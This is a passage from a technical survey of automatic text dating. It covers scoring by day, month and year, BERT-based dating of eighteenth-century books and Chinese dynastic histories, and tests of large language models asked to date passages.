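On *New York Times* articles, predicting the month and then guessing the day would give more accurate dates than predicting the day directly. The system that chose among months was right for 27.4% of articles, so picking a random day from each predicted month would give the correct day for about 0.9% of them. The system that chose among days was right for 0.72%. Its average error was 407 days, compared with about 320 days if the middle of the predicted month were used instead.

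On EventTime, the gain rises to 137 when the system predicts the day, but the average error also grows, from 36 months (3.0 years) to 1,744 days (4.8 years). The system finds the exact day of about 41 of 2,240 events, while picking a random day from each predicted month would be right for about 8. Always answering with the middle day of the period would give an average error of about 5.1 years if the events were spread evenly. The system apparently dates a few events exactly and does little better than this baseline on the rest. One possible reason for the exact matches is that the dataset has three events per day on average, so a test event may have happened on the same day as a closely related training event, such as another award at the same ceremony.

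Adding a newspaper article to each event description hardly helps models predict the exact day. With the article, the full BiTimeBERT found the right day for 2.07% of events, and plain BERT for 0.04%. TEP-Trans, which searches the archive for fifty articles, found it for 16.4%.

Part of this difference comes from the design of the classifier. BiTimeBERT's classifier has a separate set of weights for each day, and the fine-tuning data contains only two or three events per day to learn them from. TEP-Trans applies the same weights to every day, so whatever it learns from coverage in 1990 also applies to 2005. In the same tests, a rival network received the same four time series as TEP-Trans but had separate weights for each date in its last layer. It found the right month for 23.3% of events but the right day for only 1.4%. A system may therefore score low by day because it had too few examples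 of each day, even if the text contains enough evidence to identify the day.

On the London *Times*, the full model's average error already grows from 40 to 48 years when the classifier has to choose among months, and BiTimeBERT 2.0's grows from 42 to 46 years. The 40,000 fine-tuning articles come to about 15 per month, compared with over 160 per month for *The New York Times*. The three-round model predicted the right year for 18.5% of articles, so picking a month at random within each predicted year would give a month accuracy of about 1.5%. Of the two conflicting figures for its actual month accuracy, one is below that level and the other is above it, so the experiment doesn't show whether this version could identify months better than chance.

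All three versions seem to do better when tested by day than by year. Their average errors of 12,084 to 14,169 days convert to between 33 and 39 years, compared with 43 or 44 years in the test by year. However, only one of their 15,000 answers by day was exactly right, and the improvement is hard to believe. The sample contains articles from only 29,551 different days, out of about 82,000 in the period. The researchers may have counted the step from each of those days to the next as a single day, even when the gap was longer, which would make the errors look much too small. A random guess would be off by about 9,850 such steps, so if they did count this way, all three versions did worse than chance. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues left out results by day because every model did so poorly.

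### Reporting scores for several units

If a system produces one full date for each item, its accuracy can't rise as the unit gets finer, because a date that is correct to the day is also correct to the month and year. Accuracy can rise when each unit is tested separately. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), for example, two of six prompted models scored higher on days than on months.

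Language models can also know when a fact was true in one unit of time, such as days, but not in another, such as years. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that were true for a known period, such as Barack Obama's presidency. They checked whether a model gave the answer "Barack Obama" a higher probability when the question began with "In 2011" than when it began with "In 1998", and did the same with months and full dates. A fact counted as known at one unit if every correct time gave the answer a higher probability than every incorrect time did. For the five most reliable models, facts known at one unit were not known at another in 38% of cases. The standard is strict, since a single mistake in dozens of comparisons is enough to fail, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that knows the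 day will also give the right year.

It is better to compute the scores for years, months and days from one set of predictions. With a classifier, the probability of a year is the sum of the probabilities of its months. Dropping the month from the most probable answer can give a different year. If a classifier gives March 1995 a probability of 20% and ten months in 1994 8% each, the most probable month is in 1995, but the most probable year is 1994, at 80%.

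Another approach is to let the system choose its own unit. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. It gave three different days, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958. A test that scored only the exact day would give the model no credit for getting the year right. Yona and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a list of correct answers from fine to coarse. Accuracy is the share of answers that match any entry on the list, and a separate informativeness score is higher for finer matches.

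How much more a day should count than a year is partly a matter of taste. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base it on how far an answer narrows down a period of 1,000 years. A correct answer that covers *w* years earns

*G* = log(1000/*w*) / log(1000 × 365)

which is 0.18 for a century, 0.54 for a year, 0.73 for a month and 1 for a day. A wrong answer costs 1 point, and declining to answer earns 0. They tested this on the birth and death dates of well-known people. When they cut every answer from Ministral 3 3B, a small model, down to the year, its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 74.5%, without any change in what the model knew. Training the model to be vaguer only when it was unsure gave a lower accuracy, 69.5%, but raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.30, because it could still earn full marks for days.

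Which unit looks best depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. When the formula is adapted to the 7,475 days of the *New York Times* archive, a correct year earns 0.34 points and a correct month earns 0.62. Without a penalty, BiTimeBERT then averages 0.20 points per article by year and 0.19 by month, which is practically a tie. With the penalty, it averages −0.21 by year and −0.50 by month, so answering by year is clearly better, though declining to answer would be better still. Months had looked better than years when measured by gain over chance.

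A single score therefore can't replace the accuracy, the number of possible dates, the accuracy of random guessing, and the average error in years, all reported for each unit. For BiTimeBERT on the London *Times* by month, the accuracy is 2.4% with 2,627 possible months, random guessing would score 0.04%, and the average error is 48 years. The share of answers within a fixed distance of the true date would also help, as Honovich and colleagues reported for 20 and 50 years.

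## Dating books and other historical texts across centuries

Journalists usually write a newspaper article a day or two before it appears, so its publication date also dates its language. But an author may finish a book decades before a publisher prints it, and reprints can follow for centuries. Anyone who builds a dating test for books has to choose which of these dates to treat as correct, and the choice affects what a model can learn.

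### Which date counts

A book's publication date can be more than a thousand years later than the date it was written. *SIDIAC-v.2.0* (Jayatilleke, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) collects 185 works in Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka. They were published between 1800 and 1955, but the oldest date back to the 5th century. The library's catalogue listed a publication year for every book, while the researchers could find the date of writing for only 59. Some books combine an old poem with a much later commentary that makes up most of the text, and the previous version of the corpus dated these books by the poem.

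According to Jayatilleke and colleagues, several corpora of older languages list the date of composition, while the Royal Society Corpus of English scientific writing lists the year of publication. The difference hardly matters for a scientific article, but it can be large for a volume of sermons or letters.

Library catalogues also contain dates that are useless as labels. For *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a dataset made from Harvard Library's scanned books, the researchers discarded entries like "18uu", where the cataloguer knew only the century, and "9999". They also discarded the dates of periodicals, which tended to give the lifespan of the whole series instead of the year of one volume. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, merges all editions of a book and usually shows the date of the latest. As a result, *A two-sided academic landscape* (2016) found too many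 recent dates among the 600 most cited books.

Reprints cause trouble whichever date one picks. The researchers behind *Mapping Mutable Genres in Structurally Complex Volumes* (2013) extracted 32,209 volumes of fiction from HathiTrust, a digital library with books mostly from universities, and many of them were reprints. Suppose a novel from 1750 came out again in 1790 and 1850. If the labels are printing dates, the model learns that the same words belong to three different years. If all three copies have the label 1750 and a random split puts one of them in the test set, the model can date it by recognising the novel. (For literary history, the researchers saw a case for keeping reprints, since a work that publishers reprinted often may deserve more weight.)

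*What Library Digitization Leaves Out* (2020) describes a 2017 study in which Bamman and colleagues used HathiTrust texts to predict the date of first publication. Such predictions are useful because many nineteenth-century titles have no reliable date.

### A BERT model for eighteenth-century books

Rastas, Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Publication Year Prediction of Eighteenth Century Texts with the BERT Model*, used Eighteenth Century Collections Online (ECCO), Gale's collection of over 180,000 scanned books and pamphlets. It holds about 54% of the surviving works printed in the United Kingdom in that century. Cataloguers often estimated the year when a title page had none, so suspiciously many works are dated to years ending in 0 or 5. The researchers kept only eighteenth-century first editions whose dates were certain. That left 39,429 works, split into 35,487 for training,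 1,971 for tuning and 1,971 for testing.

They pretrained a new BERT model, ECCO-BERT, from scratch on the whole collection, scanning errors included. To get a date from it, they added a regression layer that turns BERT's vector for the start marker into a single number. The model did not predict the year *y* itself but the rescaled value

*y*′ = (*y* − μ) / σ

where μ is the average year of the training books and σ is their standard deviation. If μ were 1765 and σ were 30, the year 1795 would become 1. This looks like a formality, but training went badly without it. A new regression layer starts by predicting values around 0, and it takes many steps to get from there to 1750. During those steps, the huge errors also change the numbers inside BERT and damage what it learned in pretraining.

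Most of the works are far longer than the 512 tokens that BERT accepts, so the system cuts each work into segments, over 100 on average, dates each one separately, and averages the results. The researchers first used single pages or paragraphs as segments, but the model did better with longer ones, so they joined short passages up to the token limit.

For comparison, they fine-tuned three existing BERT models and trained two linear models on weighted word counts. One linear model predicts a number and the other chooses among the years. On the test works, the results in years were:

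| Model | Mean absolute error (MAE) | Standard deviation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| ECCO-BERT | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| BERT trained on historical English | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| BERT trained on modern English | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| MacBERTh, trained on English from 1450 to 1950 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| Linear classification | 12.5 | 20.2 |

Always answering 1750 would give an MAE of about 25 years if the works were spread evenly over the century. Even the linear models, which ignore word order, halve that. The modern BERT model's MAE is only 1.3 years higher than ECCO-BERT's, so most of the skill evidently comes from fine-tuning on 35,000 dated books, and pretraining on old text adds a little. ECCO-BERT's pretraining data also included the test works, though without labels, but the small gap between the two models means this can't have helped much.

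As one would expect of a regression model, ECCO-BERT tends to date the earliest works too late and the latest works too early.

### People against the model

Four people with some knowledge of early modern texts tried the same task on 167 snippets of 512 tokens. Their 277 guesses were off by 30 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for the model. Always answering 1750 would give a smaller average error than theirs if the dates were evenly spread. The comparison favors the model, which, unlike the judges, had trained on tens of thousands of dated books. Rastas and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory.

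The judges often struggled to explain their answers. When they could, they mentioned old spellings such as "newes" and "publick", and how garbled the text was. They also looked for the long s, which scanning software often misreads as an f because the letters look alike. Printers quickly gave it up around 1800. Historical clues included one snippet's mention of Lord North's resignation as prime minister in 1782, and another's mention of hot-house grapes, which gardeners were more likely to grow late in the century.

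Removing reprints did not remove all old text. One snippet came from a collection published in 1780 but was part of a poem by John Sheffield, Duke of Buckingham, who died in 1721. One of the judges got it wrong, but the collection's date is misleading because the poem's language is decades older. Anthologies and collected works contain many such passages. Averaging over a whole book doesn't help if most of its text is old.

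### What the model was using

To find out which words affected the predictions, the researchers used a method called *Integrated Gradients*. It starts with a blank text, made of padding tokens, and turns it into the real text in small steps by moving each token's vector from its blank value to its real one. At each step, it measures how strongly a small change in each vector would change the predicted year. The attribution of a token is

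*A* = (*x* − *x*₀) · ∫₀¹ *g*(α) dα

where *x* is the token's vector, *x*₀ is the vector of the padding token, and *g*(α) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the token's vector when the text is a fraction α of the way from blank to real. The researchers approximated the integral with 50 steps. A positive attribution means that the token raised the output, and a negative one that it lowered it. If BERT had split a word into pieces with attributions of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.21, the researchers gave the word the largest in size, −0.4.

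The model dated a 1797 work about the French Revolution to 1794. The words that most influenced this prediction included "French", "Revolution" and "Jacobins", as well as "1792" and two misreadings of it, "I792" and "r792". The model had apparently learned to recognize years despite scanning errors. "Publick" was among the influential words for the 1750s and "Public" was among those for the 1790s, which fits the known change in spelling.

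The linear model's weights are easier to interpret. "Soveraign" and "cloath" pointed to an early date, as did Latin and French words. "Baptizing" did too, perhaps because the mix of subjects in the collection changed over the century. "Sixpence" pointed to a later date because many later title pages state the price, but few from the first years of the century do.

The linear models were trained without any numbers, in case a book stated its own year of publication. Restoring the numbers reduced the root mean squared error only slightly, from 15.4 to 15.2 years. ECCO-BERT's input included the numbers, and it could probably make better use of them because it also processes the words around them. This may explain some of its lead over the linear models.

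These lists of words are only suggestive. Rastas and colleagues judged them by eye and write that the reason for any particular word's influence is usually very uncertain. An attribution can show that "sixpence" affected the prediction, but not whether the model connects the word with title pages, prices or the theatre.

Scanning errors may also help a model date a text. Gale scanned ECCO in two parts, using different processes. The model's mean absolute error was 5.95 years on the first part and 6.96 on the second. The researchers think this is because scan quality correlates more closely with publication year in the first part, which makes garbled text a better clue to age there. That is plausible, but the two parts also contain different books, which could explain the difference.

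### Three models for Chinese and English periods

Researchers at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies built three dating models between 2023 and 2025 and tested them all on the same two corpora. One is the Twenty-Four Histories, the official histories of China's dynasties, which cover events from about 2500 BC to AD 1600. The researchers sorted them into 12 periods by when each history was finished. The other is the Royal Society Corpus, which has 9,779 English scientific texts from 1660 to 1880, in 11 periods of 20 years. For TALM, the first model, Ren and colleagues cut both corpora into passages of thirty sentences, which gave 38,150 Chinese passages and 55,722 English ones. They randomly assigned 80% of the passages to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to testing.

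TALM gives each word a separate vector for every period, which lets it represent changes of meaning like that of "wireless". The researchers train one BERT model on the texts of each period and take its word vectors. Models trained separately arrange their vectors in unrelated directions, so the next step rotates the vectors of each period to match those of the following one:

*R* = argmin ‖*W*ₜ *Q* − *W*ₜ₊₁‖

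Here *W*ₜ contains the vectors of all words in period *t*, and *Q* can be any rotation or reflection. Rotating one period's vectors makes them comparable with the next period's without changing the angles between them, so the words within a period keep their relations to each other.

The period of a new text is unknown, so TALM can't simply look up the word vectors for that period. Instead, a transformer learns to produce suitable vectors from the context. Training penalizes differences between its vector for each word and that word's vector in the correct period, and also has it fill in hidden words. One part of TALM's network then relates the words within a sentence and another relates the sentences to each other, with the period-sensitive word vectors mixed in at every layer. The total training penalty is the sum of the penalties for errors in the period, the word vectors and the hidden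 words.

Wang, Liang and Ren (2025), in *Temporal-Aware Soft Prompt Tuning for Automatic Text Dating*, replaced this pipeline with a model called TASPT. First, they train a BERT model on pairs of texts with three tasks:

- Predict how many periods lie between the two texts, with a squared penalty for errors.
- Produce vectors from which a second network cannot tell the period. The second network tries to name the period, and a *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the correction that reaches BERT, so BERT learns to make the job harder.
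- Fill in hidden words in one text while the other is visible.

The researchers intend the first task to capture what changes in the meaning of words and the other two to capture what stays the same. They then turn the resulting representation into a *soft prompt*, a series of vectors placed in front of the text like extra words. A second BERT model predicts the period from the prompt and the text. Its own parameters stay frozen, and in the best version of TASPT only 3.4% of all parameters are adjustable at this stage.

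TASPT also multiplies the usual penalty for a wrong period by exp(tanh(*d*²)), where *d* is the distance in periods between the predicted and the true period. This factor is meant to punish distant errors more, but it stops growing after two periods. It is 1 for a correct answer, 2.14 for an error of one period and 2.72 for any larger error.

TicTac, by Ren and Peng (2025), in *TicTac*, needs no special pretraining. It fine-tunes an ordinary BERT model with *contrastive learning*, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. For a text with vector *z* and another from the same period with vector *z*ₚ, the penalty is

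−log [exp(*z* · *z*ₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(*z* · *z*ₐ / τ)]

where the sum runs over all the other texts in the training batch and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The penalty is small when texts from the same period are more similar to each other than to the rest. A second penalty of the same form pulls each text towards a learned vector for its period.

Neither of these takes account of the calendar, because a text from a neighbouring period is pushed away just like one from two centuries earlier. The order comes from another part of the penalty, based on the *earth mover's distance*. It adds up the predicted probabilities from the first period onwards and compares the running total *F* with the correct one *F*\*, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the true period:

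*L* = Σₖ (*F*(*k*) − *F*\*(*k*))²

Suppose there are four periods and the second is correct. The penalty is 1 if a model puts all the probability on the third period and 2 if it puts it all on the fourth. The standard penalty from the first section would be the same for both errors.

### Scores and ablations

The table gives macro-F1, in percent, for each new model and for the existing models that its developers ran alongside it:

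| Study | Chinese: BERT | Chinese: best existing model | Chinese: new model | English: BERT | English: best existing model | English: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALM | 80.6 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 60.8 |
| TASPT | 86.5 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| TicTac | 86.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 62.6 |

The second and third studies test TALM for comparison, and it does far worse than in its own paper. It scores 66.3 on Chinese and 53.2 on English in the TASPT study, and 73.9 and 55.8 in the TicTac study. Han Ren co-wrote all three papers, so unfamiliarity with the model is very unlikely to be the reason. Wang, Liang and Ren attribute the low scores to the random numbers from which TALM starts. Ordinary BERT scored about 6 points higher on Chinese in the later studies than in the first, which put it above TALM's original score. Differences in set-up evidently change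 scores by more than most of the improvements in the table. TicTac beats RoBERTa, a better-trained variant of BERT, by 0.4 points on Chinese, which is too little to conclude much from. Its 2.6-point lead on English is more convincing.

The researchers also removed parts of each model to see what they contributed:

| Model and removed part | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| TALM, complete | 85.0 | 60.8 |
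| … without period-specific word vectors | 81.6 | 58.1 |
| … without filling in hidden words | 78.7 | 53.5 |
| … without mixing period-sensitive vectors into the reading | 76.7 | 50.8 |
| TASPT, complete | 89.1 | 61.1 |
| … without predicting the distance between texts | 47.2 | 30.1 |
| … without hiding the period | 88.2 | 60.4 |
| … without filling in hidden words | 88.5 | 60.1 |
| TicTac, complete | 88.4 | 62.6 |
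| … without comparing texts | 88.0 | 61.9 |
| … without vectors for periods | 87.4 | 61.5 |
| … without the ordered penalty | 87.2 | 61.9 |

TALM's main idea, the period-specific vectors, is worth about 3 points. TicTac's parts are worth about 1 point or less each.

The collapse of TASPT without its distance task is weaker evidence that changes in word meaning matter than its developers suggest. The task only requires the model to judge how far apart two texts are, which it can do from names, subjects or spelling as well as from word meanings. Removing the task also leaves a representation that has been trained to conceal the period. On Chinese, a soft prompt with no knowledge of time scores 70.3, compared with 47.2 for TASPT without the distance task, so the concealing task probably causes much of the drop.

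Wang, Liang and Ren offer more direct evidence by following three Chinese words through the periods. *Zou* once meant "flee" and now means "walk", and *xin* changed from "integrity" to "believe". The model's vectors for both drift away from their Western Han versions, while those for the particle *zhi*, which has kept its function, hardly change. This suggests that the model's vectors reflect some changes of meaning, though three words can't show how much its dating depends on such changes.

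### Recognising a period or recognising a book

The Chinese scores are high partly because a model can often identify a passage's period by recognising the book it comes from. The corpus consists of 24 books, and eight of the twelve periods contain only one book, going by traditional dates of completion. All the passages from the Qing period, for example, come from the *History of Ming*, finished in 1739. Its subject is the previous dynasty, so a model can label a passage "Qing" by recognising the name of a Ming official. The researchers split the data by passage rather than by book, so the training data contains about 80% of the same history.

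Subject matter could also explain the models' mistakes. TALM dated a sentence about the general Li Ji attacking a city in Liaodong to the Song period instead of the Later Jin, shortly before. Ren and colleagues attribute such errors to the similar language of neighbouring periods. But the Later Jin book is a history of the Tang dynasty, which Li Ji served, and Song scholars wrote another, so the sentence could have come from either. Passages from the Liang period were often misdated to the Tang, possibly because Tang scholars wrote new histories of the southern dynasties that Liang authors had covered.

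Topic alone can't explain TASPT's results, though. The model correctly labelled about 90% of the Later Jin passages, although books in other classes also cover the Tang dynasty, so it must have used some difference in wording. One book per period isn't enough to tell whether that difference comes from the period or from the habits of one team of compilers.

The English corpus has many more texts, but a random split has a similar weakness there. Texts average nearly six passages each, so most test passages come from articles that also have passages in the training data. The scores are still lower because the periods are only 20 years long. TicTac picks the right period for 67.7% of passages, and that period or an adjacent one for 92.0%. Ren and Peng don't rule out topic as a clue, and their own example of texts whose age is apparent is a pair about spinning machines and the Internet.

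### Period experts and a gate

In her University of Vienna master's thesis, *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, Dvorkina (2025) dated whole books with a generative model. After cleaning, her corpus contained 295 British and Irish texts from 1710 to 1920, which she divided into three 70-year periods. She dropped the letters because one volume could span more than a century. For each period, she fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo, an open language model with a billion parameters. Each of these *experts* predicted text from its own period better than the other two did.

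A small network called a *gate* combines the experts. It takes the average of the vectors of all the words in a passage and computes three weights that add up to 1, one for each expert. Dvorkina trained the gate with the correct period as the label. When the system predicts text, the weights determine how much each expert contributes. To get a year for a whole book, she averaged the weights over its passages and applied the formula

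year = *b* + 70 × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (*p*₂ + *p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the weights of the earlier and the later of the two strongest experts, and *b* is the boundary between their periods. Edmund Burke's speech on conciliation with America, from 1775, received weights of 0.33, 0.46 and 0.21. The two strongest experts meet at 1780, so the result is 1780 + 70 × 0.13/0.79, or about 1791.

On 34 test texts, three versions of the system were off by an average of about 24 years. If the texts were spread evenly over the 210 years, random guessing would be off by an average of 70 years, and always answering 1815 by about 52. Two of the versions dated the longest test text, over a million words of *Chambers's Edinburgh Journal* from 1852, to within a few years of its true date.

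The experts play almost no role in the dating. The gate receives only averaged word vectors, without word order, so the method is closer to the old word-count models than to a language model that processes sentences. This may be why the MAE stayed at 24.1 years with seven-billion-parameter experts, even though they predicted the test texts much better. Dvorkina could also have dated each text by the expert that predicted it best, as in the Arabic project from the first section, but the thesis doesn't report such a test.

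When the gate is nearly certain of the middle period, the formula can also give a much earlier date after a small shift in weight toward the late period. Weights of 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01 for the early, middle and late periods give 1844, but weights of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04 give 1786. This may add to the errors for texts from 1780–1850, which were the largest, at over 31 years on average.

Some of the worst errors seem to come from confusion over genre. All three versions dated Joseph Butler's 1726 sermons on human nature about 60 years too late. Dvorkina suggests that their abstract style resembles the philosophical prose of the later eighteenth century. Thomas Malthus's essay on population and Charles Darwin's *Voyage of the Beagle* were also dated about 60 years too late, and both resemble the scientific writing of later decades. She notes that her experiments did not control for genre, topic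 or author. Fiction's share of the words in her test set also varied, from 57% in the earliest period to 8% in the latest.

### Telling language from topic, print and scanning

Giving a model only measurements of form is one way to reduce the influence of topic. *Decoding the Past* (2025) does roughly this for English texts from five centuries, using features such as how well a text compresses, how its vocabulary is structured, how hard it is to read, and whether it contains new words. A classifier based on decision trees found the right century for 76.7% of texts and the right decade for 26.1%, compared with 20% and 2.3% for random guessing. These features therefore carry a good deal of information about a text's age, even though they don't track particular people or events. New words do bring in some topic, because many of them name new things.

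But scanning errors also affect measurements of form. *Institutional Books* (2026), a later project on the Harvard collection, measured how hard its texts are for a small modern language model to predict. The score, *bits per byte*, is the average amount of information the model lacks about each byte of text. For the typical book, it falls from about 2.5 in the seventeenth century to 1.4 in the mid-nineteenth and 1.0 in the mid-twentieth. The score could date a book roughly, but old spelling and bad scans both raise it. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) measured the share of sentences without an error in HathiTrust and found that scan quality there also improves with the year of publication.

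Clean transcriptions would separate the two causes. People have accurately transcribed 2,473 works in ECCO, and *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) describes a dataset that pairs these transcriptions page by page with the scanner's output. If ECCO-BERT were run on both versions and dated the clean pages much less accurately, it would be relying heavily on scanning errors. A fair test would also need a model fine-tuned on clean text, because models generally do worse on input that differs from their training data. Rastas and colleagues did not try this.

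Reprints, which they removed from their experiments, would also make a good test. The content of a reprint is old, but the paper, type and often the spelling are new. *Matching Meaning at Scale* (2026), a study of John Locke's influence on eighteenth-century writing, links the editions of each work in ECCO through a library catalogue that gives their years. A model could date a 1710 edition and a 1790 edition of the same treatise. If it dated both near 1710, it would be relying on wording and subject. If it dated the second closer to 1790, it would be using spelling, typography or scan quality. Repeating the test with clean transcriptions of both editions could show whether spelling was responsible.

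How much this matters depends on the use. For a librarian with an undated pamphlet from ECCO, every clue can help, including the price on the title page and scanning errors that turn the long s into an f. Someone who applies the same model to a typed transcription or to another library's scans loses some of these clues and may be misled by others.

Testing whether a model has learned the language of a period requires authors and books that are absent from its training data, and preferably subjects that occur in several periods. For English, researchers could have the model date sermons from 1726 and 1790 by preachers who are not in that data. The Chinese corpus allows such a test for only a few periods. Eight of the histories date from the Tang, so researchers could train a model on seven and test it on the eighth. For periods with a single history, they would first have to add other books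 from the same time.

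## Asking large language models when a passage was written

The dating models described so far all learned from collections of dated texts. A user can instead paste a passage into a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o and ask when it was written, without first training the model for the task. In March 2026, Raihan and Zampieri published a test of seven models, the newest from 2024. Three were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and four were small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA, Gemma 2, Mistral and Nemotron).

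They used three corpora. Colonia has over five million tokens of Portuguese from the 16th to the early 20th century, including whole novels, and the task is to pick the right century out of five. The Corpus of Late Modern English Texts (CLMET) has 34 million words of British English from 1710 to 1920, in the same three 70-year periods that Dvorkina used. The third corpus, DTE, comes from SemEval-2015, a competition for language software, and consists of short English news snippets from 1700 to 2010. (The paper traces them to *The Spectator*, a British weekly, but its samples include grain deliveries in Chicago and blankets priced in dollars, so other newspapers probably contributed too.)

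The prompt lists the possible periods, shows a passage of 10, 50 or 100 tokens, and asks for one label and nothing else. In a second version, five passages with their correct labels come first. Raihan and Zampieri also fine-tuned the open models on each corpus. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, on weighted word counts. The macro-F1 scores for 100-token passages were:

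| Model | Setting | Colonia | CLMET | DTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier (SVM) | trained | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | no examples / five | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no examples / five | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no examples / five | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 | no examples / five / fine-tuned | 0.36 / 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.34 / 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.52 / 0.78 |
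| Mistral | no examples / five / fine-tuned | 0.34 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 0.46 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.48 / 0.76 |
| Nemotron | no examples / five / fine-tuned | 0.33 / 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.31 / 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.29 / 0.44 / 0.71 |
| LLaMA | no examples / five / fine-tuned | 0.26 / 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.49 / 0.66 |

Without examples, the commercial models do about as well as the word classifier, which learned from a full training set. With five examples, GPT-4o does much better than the classifier on all three corpora. Five passages are too few to teach a model the history of Portuguese, so they presumably help it apply what it learned in training, for instance by showing what a typical text from each century looks like in the corpus.

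The small models do badly from prompts alone. On CLMET, they score between 0.28 and 0.35 without examples, while random guessing among three equally common periods would score about 0.33. On ten-token passages, their scores drop to between 0.14 and 0.18. Giving every passage the same label would score 0.17, so these models may have chosen one period for most passages, or given answers that weren't on the list.

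Fine-tuning greatly improves the language models' scores, but only five of the twelve fine-tuned scores beat the word classifier. None of those five is on CLMET, and LLaMA scores below the classifier on every corpus. The word classifier is therefore worth trying first for someone with enough labelled texts to fine-tune a small language model.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the paper reports neither the number of test passages nor a margin of error. Some scores, oddly, fall when the passages get longer. With five examples, Claude's score on DTE drops from 0.85 to 0.74, and LLaMA's score on Colonia drops from 0.35 to 0.22.

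### What a longer passage adds

Averaging over models and corpora smooths out some of these irregularities:

| Average macro-F1 | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Commercial models, no examples | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Commercial models, five examples | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Open models, no examples | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Open models, five examples | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

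With ten tokens, the word classifier beats all three commercial models almost everywhere. (The one exception is GPT-4o with examples on Colonia.) Ten tokens are only seven or eight words, and most runs of eight words contain nothing that belongs to a particular period. If each token has a probability *p* of being a telltale one, such as an obsolete spelling or the name of an invention, the probability that a passage of *n* tokens contains at least one is

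1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 2%, the formula gives 18% for 10 tokens, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. Real clues aren't independent, but the formula shows why the first fifty tokens would help more than the next fifty.

The paper doesn't explain why the commercial models gain so much more from length than the word classifier does. They may be better at combining clues. One sample snippet from DTE contains a prediction of what share of Edison's electricity will be nuclear "by 1971". A word count includes "1971" and "nuclear", but a language model can also use the future tense to infer that the snippet was written before 1971, much as Chambers's system did with the planetarium. Longer passages also make it easier to recognise the book they come from, which would raise the scores even if the models didn't work out the date from the text.

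### What a correct century is worth

A model that always answers 1750 for eighteenth-century books gets the century right but is off by about 25 years on average. Always answering the midpoint of a 70-year period gives an average error of 17.5 years. A perfect score on Colonia or CLMET therefore wouldn't show that a model can find the year.

Errors near the boundaries do give some indication of precision, though. Suppose that the Portuguese texts are spread evenly over the five centuries and that a system is off by *e* years, with *e* less than 100, equally often in either direction. It then names the wrong century with probability 0.8 × *e*/100, where the factor is 0.8 because an error past either end of the range crosses no boundary. If GPT-4o's 0.96 means that about 4% of its answers are wrong, *e* is only 5 years. ECCO-BERT, which had trained on 35,000 dated books, was off by 8.7 years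 on passages five times as long. It seems more likely that few texts in Colonia lie close to a boundary, or that GPT-4o had been trained on some of them, than that it dates texts this precisely.

For DTE, even the width of the classes is unclear. The paper's overview mentions about four intervals of roughly a century each, but its sample prompt lists sixteen periods of 20 years. GPT-4o's score of 0.91 would be far more impressive with sixteen periods. The word classifier's score suggests periods longer than 20 years. According to *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026), Szymanski and Lynch's system for the 2015 competition had a best accuracy of 73.3% with 50-year periods, so it would be surprising if a plain word classifier did about as well with 20-year periods from ten tokens.

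Wide classes also affect a second experiment by Raihan and Zampieri, who had the commercial models write new passages in the style of each period. The open models then dated these passages, and their scores stayed within 0.12 of those on real texts. This was a lenient test of the imitations, because CLMET ends in 1920 and the models had to assign even modern-sounding prose to one of a few old periods. The researchers had nevertheless assumed that similar scores would mean the imitations were good. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used a fine-tuned dating model that could also choose modern years. GPT-4o continued passages from books of 1905–1914, and the dating model's estimates for the results peaked in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen twenty examples of the period's prose.

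### Large models on the Chinese histories

A year before, Wang, Liang and Ren, the developers of TASPT, had reported near-total failure. They prompted three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without examples, to choose among the 12 periods of the Chinese histories or the 11 periods of the Royal Society texts. In percent, with TASPT for comparison:

| Model | Chinese: F1 | Chinese: exact period | Chinese: within one period | English: F1 | English: exact period | English: within one period |
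|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.3 | 6.7 | 58.1 | 15.9 | 20.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 1.9 | 14.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 14.0 |
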